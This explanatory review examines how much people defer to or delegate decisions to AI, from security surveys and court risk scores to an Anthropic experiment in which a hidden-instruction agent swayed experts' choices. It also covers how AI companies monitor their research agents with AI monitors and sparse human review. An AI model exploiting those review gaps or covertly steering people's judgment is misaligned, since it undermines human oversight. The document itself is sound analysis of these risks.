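Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through conferences on agents, online courses and their own professional networks, so the results describe teams near the leading edge. Typical companies may well have given their agents less freedom. But the teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are several generations old as of December 2026, and developers may have loosened the limits on their agents since then.

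### Illumio's 70 percent

A 2026 survey by the security company Illumio suggests a much faster handover. Seventy percent of organisations delegate decisions to AI that a person would have made 12 months earlier, according to TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves*. Only 49 percent can see and audit what their agents do.

The 70 percent is a share of organisations, and an organisation counts if it hands over just one kind of decision. Suppose 100 organisations each make 1,000 security decisions a day, and 70 of them let AI dismiss one type of false alarm that accounts for 2 percent of their decisions. AI would then make only 1.4 percent of all the decisions. "Delegate" can also mean anything from taking AI's advice to letting it act alone. When Illumio asked more specific questions, the figures were less than half as large: 32 percent let AI carry out investigations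 without human oversight, and 29 percent let it deploy code changes unsupervised.

The 12-month figure is weak evidence of speed because it relies on people's memories of how things used to be instead of an earlier survey. Respondents may date a change to the past year because that is when they noticed it.

The choice of respondents can raise a figure just as much. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its training programme for small businesses and found that 86 percent used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Census Bureau's figure for firms in general is about 25 percent. Owners who join a bank's business programme and later answer its questions about AI are probably keener on new technology than the average small-business owner. TechRadar doesn't report how many organisations Illumio surveyed or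 how Illumio found them, so the 70 percent can't be generalised to all organisations.

Illumio, whose spokesman advises setting strict limits on what agents can access, sells software that restricts which parts of a company's network a program can reach. Confluent, which sells tools for streaming data, found that 91 percent of leaders would feel more confident using AI if it had real-time data. A vendor can get a useful result without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, grouping the answers and publicising the most striking percentage. For example, the *Work AI Index* from Glean, which sells AI tools for the workplace, reports that 69 percent of AI users have passed along AI work that they hadn't reviewed, didn't fully understand or couldn't defend. That figure counts someone who checked a spreadsheet carefully but couldn't explain one formula together with someone who never opened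 it.

Commercial interest can also lead vendors to understate delegation. A company selling agents to hospitals, for example, would rather report that doctors approve everything. A vendor's finding may still be true. The Cigna records show that people do sign off on machine output they haven't read, so Glean's result is believable evidence that the habit exists, even if 69 percent is a poor estimate of how common it is.

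### What people say and what they do

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines delegation more strictly than the four levels imply. Under its definition, a person delegates when they adopt an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Asking a chatbot about chest pain isn't necessarily delegation, but staying at home because of its answer may be. A caseworker who studies an AI system's draft before signing it wouldn't be delegating.

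Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno conclude that, by this standard, the evidence doesn't yet establish widespread delegation. Most of the studies they cite on health, law, finance and personal advice measure what people intend to do, would be willing to do or say they have done. Earlier research on automation gives reason to expect errors in both directions, since people sometimes follow a machine too readily and sometimes reject it after seeing one mistake. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno propose observing what people do when the AI's advice conflicts with their own earlier view or with an expert's. They would also record whether people search less, spend less time weighing alternatives and ask for fewer second opinions.

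Firms' stated intentions can be an unreliable guide to what they will do. In late 2026, AI use in the Census survey was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. In 2025, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14 percent reported in 2026 that it had. Because these errors run in opposite directions, no single adjustment would correct for both.

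Records of behaviour are not necessarily more reliable than surveys. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, about twice the share that told the Census Bureau they used one. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the payment data come from customers of Ramp, a financial software company. Those customers differ from American firms in general, so the gap doesn't show that firms under-report their use.

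Surveys and usage logs also seem to conflict on how much work people hand over. Two thirds of AI-using firms told the Census Bureau that they use AI only to assist workers, whereas Anthropic classed 77 percent of its business customers' use as automated in August 2025. Much of the gap comes from what each source counts. A firm counts once in the survey however much it uses AI, while one customer's software can send Anthropic millions of requests. The categories differ too. If a manager has Claude write a whole dismissal letter from one instruction and then rewrites half of it, the manager would probably call that assistance, but Anthropic's classifier would label it automation.

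Surveys and usage logs agree more closely on how long agents run. Most of the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey stopped within ten steps, and Claude Code took around ten actions per instruction, though a "step" and an "action" may not cover the same amount of work. Linking survey answers to the same people's logs, as Anthropic did for about 9,700 responses, could show whether people describe their own use accurately, but it wouldn't show whether a caseworker would reject a bad recommendation. Researchers have to test that by giving caseworkers some bad recommendations and recording what they do.

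## Experiments on whether the person still decides

Researchers test whether people would have chosen the same outcome without the AI, because approval alone doesn't show this. They compare what people decide with and without the AI's output, or plant wrong recommendations and count how many of the errors people catch.

### Measuring the influence behind an approval

Suppose caseworkers decide 1,000 claims without seeing the AI's recommendations and agree with the AI on 700. A similar group sees the recommendations before deciding the same claims and agrees on 940. The recommendations changed 240 outcomes, or 24 percent, even though caseworkers formally made every decision. Unaided caseworkers would have disagreed with the AI on 300 claims, so people gave way on 80 percent of those.

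The override rate in the second group is 6 percent. It would be the same if unaided caseworkers had agreed with the AI on 930 claims, but then the AI would have changed only ten outcomes. An override rate therefore doesn't measure influence unless we also know what people would have decided alone. The 240 is also a net figure. If some caseworkers distrust the AI and reject 20 answers they would have reached by themselves, the recommendations must have changed 260 other outcomes to match the AI's answers.

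This comparison doesn't show whether the AI improved the decisions, since the 240 changes could be corrections or new mistakes. Planting errors among the recommendations helps researchers tell the difference. Suppose a supervisor mixes ten wrong recommendations into a batch of 100, and the caseworkers reject six of the 100. If all six were planted errors, the caseworkers caught 60 percent of them. If all six were sound recommendations, the caseworkers caught none of the errors and added six mistakes of their own. Researchers therefore need to measure override rates separately for right and wrong recommendations.

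Some decisions have no right answer, so nobody can plant an error. In that case researchers can randomly choose which of two options, A or B, the AI favours, and calculate

influence = P(person chooses A | AI favours A) − P(person chooses A | AI favours B)

The result is zero if the AI makes no difference and one if people always follow it.

Researchers usually test for automation bias by planting errors. The bias includes both following a machine's wrong instruction and overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to point out an event, students who had the aid missed it more often than students who had none. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, described in a Financial Times column in The Straits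 Times, almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road. They needed no expertise to see the object, so a lack of it doesn't explain why they didn't brake.

### Judges and risk scores

American judges have had risk scores for years, and their use of them suggests that people do not always defer to machines. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider such a score when deciding whether to free a defendant before trial. The score estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. For defendants at low or moderate risk, release without money bail became the default, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

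In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson calculated that about 90 percent of defendants would have been released immediately without money bail if judges had followed the recommendations. At the first decision, judges released fewer than a third this way. The law initially changed how judges set bail, but much of the change disappeared within a few years as judges returned to their old habits.

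Judges who override a risk score are exercising their own judgement, but the result can be worse than following the score. The economist Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that Kentucky judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate risk.

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a score for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent offences, to keep those least likely to reoffend out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that the scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But the judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, whom the score rates as risky because of their age. Courts have long treated youth as a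 reason for a milder sentence, so these judges were pursuing a goal that the score leaves out. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use them less over time.

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is stronger evidence because chance determined which cases came with a score. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 of the cases in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023). In some, but not others, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants by their age and criminal history and recommends how strict the conditions of release should be. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. In the benefits office, this would mean agreement on about 700 claims with or without the AI.

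A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found that the recommendations didn't significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, so ignoring it was reasonable in this court, whether or not the judge knew this.

### Biased recommendations in hiring

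People gave recommendations far more weight in a University of Washington experiment on hiring. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) had more than 500 people choose the best candidates for one of 16 occupations. Some participants had no AI. Others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured candidates in line with racial stereotypes about the occupation, favoured candidates against those stereotypes, or chose at random among equally qualified candidates.

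Without AI, people chose mostly white candidates 49.3 percent of the time. That rate rose to 90.4 percent when the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs and fell to 9.3 percent when it favoured non-white candidates. Reversing the AI's bias therefore changed the rate by about 81 percentage points. Since people followed the AI almost equally in both directions, agreement with its stereotypes can't explain much of the effect.

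Wilson and Caliskan conclude that AI seriously threatens people's ability to decide for themselves. But the nearly even split without AI suggests that the candidates were about equally strong, and someone with no clear preference may accept any tie-breaker. So fewer than 90 percent of people might follow the AI if it rejected an obviously better candidate. The experiment still shows how discrimination could get past human approval. An employer reviewing the choices one at a time could find each one defensible, even though over 1,000 shortlists the AI would raise the number of mostly white selections from about 490 to about 900.

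These participants at least saw everyone the AI had passed over, unlike recruiters who open only the top-ranked applications.

### Experts and the agent's randomly assigned view

People might defer less when they know the subject well. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences.

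Each participant worked with Claude Code to estimate whether an advice programme had made the farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, then recommended expanding or ending the programme. To make the estimate, they had to choose how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms to cover and how to weight the data. Each choice had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

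Participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time and the other option 14 percent of the time, a difference that puts the agent's influence at 72 percentage points. If nobody picked an option because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined about 72 percent of these decisions. In the other 28 percent, participants would have made the same choice either way, and half of those choices matched the agent's. Agreement ranged from 81 percent on which farms to cover to 92 percent on how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

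Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that participants who had expressed a preference before the agent made its case switched 60 percent of the time when it argued for the other option, compared with 6 percent when it agreed with them. This is close to the question about the 300 disputed claims in the benefits office, where people gave way in 80 percent of cases. The result also counts against the idea that the agent only influenced people who had no opinion.

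The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. Fifty-four percent of participants recommended expansion when the agent favoured it, compared with 36 percent when the agent favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was statistically significant in the unadjusted analysis (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for participants' characteristics (p = 0.069). By that stage participants had an estimate to compare with a threshold of a 3 to 4 percent productivity gain, so the agent had less room to persuade them.

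But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the final recommendations from the agent's assigned views alone, compared with 61 percent by always guessing the more common answer. So an analyst can apply the final threshold quite independently to a number that the agent has largely shaped. Someone who recorded only the last approval would miss most of that influence.

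When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent of participants repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, some almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more of the credit. This is a serious problem for surveys that ask managers whether they or the AI make the decisions, because managers can answer honestly and still be wrong.

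TecnoAndroid argues that an expert who is persuaded by a sound argument can still be thinking independently. Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many participants were persuaded and how many just went along. No one in the study heard the same arguments from a human colleague, who might have swayed them as much. Even so, the coin flip determined which side got an advocate. An expert who hears a good argument for only one side, when an equally good one exists for the other, has let somebody else choose what to consider.

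The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The researchers strengthened the agent's views to measure their influence, so ordinary use of Claude Code may sway people less. They tested only one model on one task. They also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026). Late registration gives less protection against researchers choosing whichever test gives the best result. Still, a flexible choice of tests would not easily explain an effect as large as 72 points.

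### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a narrow task but keeps control of the problem. For example, a caseworker who adds up payslips on a calculator is offloading, while one who asks a chatbot whether the claimant qualifies and copies the answer has surrendered the decision.

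The two Wharton researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is five cents. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

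In one of three experiments, 359 people followed a chatbot's correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Someone who checked every answer successfully would have followed all of the correct advice and none of the wrong advice, so the 13-point gap shows that people did some checking, but not much. Across all three experiments, participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 percent of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

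These rates overstate how often the chatbot changed people's minds, because someone who agreed with it that the answer was ten cents might have said ten cents anyway. Comparing people who had the chatbot with people who answered unaided is more informative. In the first experiment, Shaw and Nave found that access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 points when the chatbot was wrong. Both effects are large, but much smaller than the rates at which people followed the advice, partly because people didn't always consult the chatbot.

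A third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether people check AI advice more when they have a reason to. Half of them earned a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Their rejection of faulty advice rose from 20 to 42 percent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Deference can therefore be reduced, but feedback at work is rarely immediate, and even with it these participants failed to reject more than half of the faulty advice.

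In July 2026, the Italian researchers Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro reported similar results from five experiments with 3,132 people. According to TecnoAndroid, they asked hard questions, let people answer that they didn't know, and supplied AI hints that were always wrong. With the hints, far fewer people said they didn't know, accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly, so the improvement in the Wharton experiment may have come more from immediate feedback than from money.

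### Why judges defer less than chatbot users

A risk score estimates only the chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss court. Judges also consider guilt, age, the seriousness of the offence and the claims of the victim, so they can accept the score and still reach a different decision. A chatbot usually answers the whole question and gives reasons that the person can repeat. Steven Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely indicates that a subject is outside its area.

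If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, newspapers may report the mistake, whereas nobody can know that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. That gives judges a reason to override lenient recommendations. Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations in Kentucky nevertheless influenced judges independently of the risk scores behind them. Albright suggests that a recommendation shields the judge from some of the blame if the release goes wrong. People may therefore follow a machine's recommendation to reduce their share of the blame, even when they don't think it is better than their own judgment.

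Experience and independence probably matter too. Judges had decided bail and sentences for years before they had the scores, and no manager could easily make them follow the scores. The participants in the Wharton experiments were solving unfamiliar puzzles for small stakes. But expertise didn't protect the analysts in Anthropic's study, which suggests that arguments from an agent that is also doing the work are harder to resist than a score alone.

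The court studies tested much older tools, so they can't show how judges would respond to a language model that drafted a ruling. Courts and chat assistants differ in the people involved, their incentives and the technology, and no experiment has separated the effects of all three.

### When following the machine is the better choice

Deferring to a more accurate system can be the right choice. Suppose an AI decides 90 of 100 claims correctly, and a caseworker working alone gets 70 right. If the caseworker approves every AI recommendation, 90 decisions are correct. If the caseworker overrides ten recommendations, the result improves only if more than five of the ten were wrong. A caseworker who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones makes the results worse by overriding them.

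Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was the stronger partner and to improve it when the person was. Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them tested weaker systems than those in use in 2026. If AI is now the stronger partner in more tasks, human overrides may do harm in more of them.

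The later experiments show why this argument doesn't justify deference in general. The Wharton participants followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice, so whether they gained or lost depended on the chatbot's reliability. Deference is justified only if someone has checked the system's accuracy on cases like the one at hand. In Anthropic's study, both options were defensible, so accuracy couldn't determine which to choose. Even with better predictions of reoffending, judges in Virginia would still have had to decide whether to punish a 19-year-old more severely for being young.

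Deference that makes sense for each individual can also cause a collective problem. According to Mediafax, the Anthropic study's researchers warn that if research teams that should check each other all use the same model, they may reach the same conclusion because they share the model's preferences. Ten agreeing reports would then contain less independent evidence than they appear to.

When a person defers to an AI, the AI settles the outcome, even if deferring is wise. People should therefore count deferring as delegation, whether they want machines to decide more or less.

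### What carries over to real work

Professionals do reject AI recommendations in their own work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied an AI "Companion" in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks. The Companion drafts a ticket with its findings, a verdict and a recommendation. The study compared the drafts of 108 tickets with the versions the analysts filed. The analysts kept the recommendation in 74. Of 40 alerts that the Companion had called uncertain, they closed 26 as benign and left 12 as uncertain.

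Analysts who struck out the AI's recommendation still reused a median of 94.2 percent of its draft, compared with 97.2 percent among those who kept the recommendation. Measuring influence by how much AI text survived would therefore make the two groups look almost equally deferential. The override rate can also mislead, because tickets with a benign finding contain no recommendation to reject. Including them lowers the rate even if the analyst read every word. The study had no group that worked without the AI, so it can't show how many of the 74 recommendations changed what an analyst would have done.

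Laboratory experiments could overstate or understate how much people defer to AI at work. Professionals may defer less because they know their field, could lose their jobs over a mistake and can learn where a tool fails. But they also face pressures that most experiments leave out. Participants in Anthropic's study spent about an hour on one analysis, while Cigna's doctors spent seconds on a claim and some of UnitedHealth's staff had targets tied to an algorithm's predictions. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), reviewers at AI companies face so much AI output that they must either approve it without proper checks or pass the review to more AI agents.

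Showing people alternatives may help. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) showed participants several ways an agent could have analysed the same data, along with the different results. Participants had rarely considered alternatives on their own. After seeing them, some became less certain, some settled on the middle result and others tried to find the single correct analysis. A few wanted the agent to mark one analysis as preferred, one of them partly so they could disagree with it. Marking one might well bring back the deference that the alternatives were meant to reduce.

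As one remedy, the Anthropic study proposes that experts state their own view before the agent gives its recommendation. This would also improve measurement, because an organisation could compare the two and see how often people change their minds. A benefits office could do this for a random sample of claims and get its own equivalents of the 700 and 940 figures from ordinary work, without planting errors.

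### Why there is no trend yet

A single experiment measures how strongly people defer under particular conditions. To find out whether deference is growing, researchers would have to repeat the same test on comparable people over several years. Comparing different studies wouldn't show this, because a study's design can change the result more than several years of AI progress might. In the third Wharton experiment, for example, a small bonus and instant feedback doubled how often people rejected wrong advice.

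A falling override rate in an office's own records could mean either that the AI has improved or that caseworkers have become less careful. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10 percent of claims and caseworkers catch half of the errors, so they override 5 percent of its recommendations. If a better model is wrong on only 4 percent and they still catch half, the override rate falls to 2 percent, though they are as careful as before. Regularly planting errors and tracking the share that caseworkers catch would help distinguish the two explanations.

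AI systems can also take over more decisions as their use spreads, even if people defer to them no more than before. If an AI changes the outcome of 24 percent of the claims it is used on, and its use spreads from 10 to 30 percent of claims, the share of all outcomes it changes rises from 2.4 to 7.2 percent. Less deference as people gain experience could offset this growth. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia came to defer less to risk scores, which lost some of their effect over several years.

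## How far AI companies have handed research to their own systems

AI use has probably spread furthest inside the companies that build AI. AI agents do much of the work of developing new models there, and some of the decisions involved are hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, call delegating this research to AI agents "handoff". They divide it into execution (doing the work), review (checking the agents' work and conduct) and decision-making (setting research directions and authorising major steps).

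A company can hand over execution, review and decision-making separately. For example, a person may design an experiment, an agent may write all the code, and another person may read the code and decide whether to run it. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that companies have nearly finished handing over execution, are quickly handing over review, and still leave the main decisions to people. They want governments to require more disclosure, because each company now chooses what to publish and how to measure it. Most available figures therefore come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and few are comparable.

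### Code and agent workdays

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025, and it was over 90 percent by November 2026.

However, Claude's share of the code can be larger than the share of engineers' former work it has taken over, because the total amount of code has grown. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Someone who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800. If Claude wrote 700 of them, its share would be 87.5 percent, even though the engineer still wrote 100 lines a day. Claude has clearly taken over some of the old work too, since one employee reported writing no code for about five months. But some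 of the code is for jobs nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

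OpenAI instead publishes a measure of time. As of November 2026, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If agent days and human days counted equally, agents would account for 85 percent of the time worked. But agent time is a poor measure of delegation, because a company can increase it by running more copies. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. That is up to 110,000 eight-hour workdays, about as many as 440 people work in a year. A few such projects could raise the ratio sharply without people giving up any more decisions.

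### What "AI leads" means

Anthropic also tracks delegation on a six-level scale that researchers at Epoch AI proposed in June 2026. The levels run from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

| Automation level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI research work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | People do everything | Under 10% for AL0, AL1 and AL2 together |
| AL1 and AL2 | AI gives more limited help than at AL3 | (included above) |
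| AL3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large parts under close direction; people make the calls and combine the parts | Roughly 64% or more |
| AL4, "AI leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level request; people supervise, correct and approve | 26% |
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously | None |

The share of Anthropic's AI research and development work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Suppose a researcher asks Claude whether removing duplicate documents from the training data would improve a model. Claude may choose what counts as a duplicate, which documents to sample and which tests to run. The researcher can step in at any point and approves the finding at the end. This is close to the level at which the system proposes and a person must approve,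 except that Claude has already made many smaller choices. Experts in Anthropic's experiment picked the option their agent favoured 86 percent of the time, so the researcher's approval doesn't prove that those choices were the researcher's own.

The 26 percent figure is not enough to support Pistillo and colleagues' conclusion that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. People still approve the output at AL4, and the figure combines all kinds of research work, so it could have risen because Claude took the lead in cleaning data or fixing code.

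They are more convincing when they warn that an average can hide a fully delegated project. If AI led every task in one line of research, that line could run with little human input while the company-wide share stayed at 26 percent. They want companies to report the level for each type of task and to flag any line of research that AI leads throughout. OpenAI publishes agents' success rates on the same list of research tasks, but not their automation levels, so its share can't be compared with Anthropic's. Anthropic acknowledges that the field lacks standard methods and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

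### Two curves through the same two points

A rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months means that the share doubled about every five and a half weeks. Two more doublings would take it past 100 percent. Forecasters often use a logistic curve for a share like this. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and flattens as it approaches a ceiling:

s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where s(t) is the share at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and m is the time when the share reaches half the ceiling.

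Suppose the February figure was exactly 1 percent and the ceiling is 100 percent. The odds of AI leading a piece of work were then 1 to 99 in February, or about 0.01, and 26 to 74 in August, or 0.35. They rose about 35-fold in six months, or 1.81-fold a month. At that rate, AI's share would reach 50 percent (odds of 1) 1.8 months after August and 90 percent (odds of 9) after about five and a half.

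Suppose AI can lead at most 40 percent of the work, perhaps because the rest requires judgement it lacks or because the company reserves the rest for people. A curve with this ceiling passes through the same two points, but its growth would already have peaked in July.

| | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1% | 1% |
| August 2026 | 26% | 26% |
| October 2026 | 53% | 35% |
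| December 2026 | 79% | 39% |
| February 2027 | 92% | 40% |

Two readings are too few to test a formula with three adjustable numbers, so both curves fit perfectly. The starting value is also uncertain, because "under 1 percent" could mean 0.5 percent, and the uncapped curve would then reach 90 percent about a month earlier. If much of the rise came when staff got access to one much better model, a smooth curve has the wrong shape. A reading for December would do more than any extrapolation to show which curve is closer, because the two differ by 40 percentage points that month.

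The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, extrapolated Anthropic's data to forecast that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by that December. Full automation would go beyond what either curve measures, because people would still supervise the work and approve the results even if AI led all of it.

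### Who checks the agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and other AI systems did nearly all the monitoring. One monitor checks each action before it takes effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed that month, according to Business Today. A second system reads the agents' records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week, of which people read about 50.

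These numbers imply that the agents produce between 50 and 100 million records a week, and that a person reads about one in every one to two million. The share is larger at OpenAI, where Pistillo and colleagues infer from the company's figures that monitors escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 records of agents' coding work for human review.

These shares cover only checks for harmful or unwanted behaviour. They don't count an engineer reading Claude's code before accepting it, so people may still read other work that agents produce. Pistillo and colleagues note that most public data on review concern this kind of monitoring. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of agents' ordinary work a person reads properly.

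Output has grown so much that an engineer who reviewed code for an hour a day in 2024 would now need the whole working day, so thorough reading is unlikely. Anthropic has a Claude reviewer check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude.ai. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds protection, but the test doesn't show how carefully engineers read a change that Claude has already passed.

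A review team that can handle a quiet week may be far too small in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, people would need almost two years to read them all, though a company could assign more staff or have them work faster. In a real case at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, so the agent had plenty of time to act before people could stop it.

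Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring human review by planting errors and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray feeds. Outside testers have planted problems to test the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has published a comparable test of the people who review work after the monitors do.

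### Research directions and releases

People still set the broad research agenda, and senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees approve major steps. But the public evidence about approvals consists largely of company policies, which show only who formally decides. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using planted errors to test the people who authorise such steps as well. They also want each company to list the decisions it will never delegate. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it was considering requiring human approval of "certain decisions", but did not specify which.

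It is harder to say who sets research directions, because that can mean choosing the problem or choosing the experiments. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision each team closed. Two people closed about 23 percent in a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

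Anthropic says the only meaningful human role in this project was setting the direction, meaning that people chose the problem and how to score the results. The agents designed every experiment. Pistillo and colleagues count choosing experiments as part of setting direction, so by their definition people had already delegated some of that role. A project with a clear score is easy to delegate, but the choice of which problem matters is harder to hand over because nobody can grade it until much later, if at all.

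Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work when a person had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with what the person did. It preferred the suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for the best model of April 2026. The researchers picked moments when the person's choice left room for improvement, so the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than people in general. The test also didn't measure how often people let Claude choose the next step.

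Pistillo and colleagues predict that AI companies will soon hand research over to their own systems completely, so that no person directs, does, reviews or authorises any of the work. They write that the companies expect this in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI has stated a narrower goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A company could build such a system and still require a person to approve each training run.

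### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

Claude's share of the work doesn't show whether research has become faster. The nonprofit METR investigated that question inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, headcount, code output, spending on agents and internal surveys. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key employees, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic supplied most of what METR asked for and withheld a few items.

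METR relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

After considering the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This wider range is a better guide than a confidence interval, which reflects scatter in the scores but not the chance that the index measures the wrong thing. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less.

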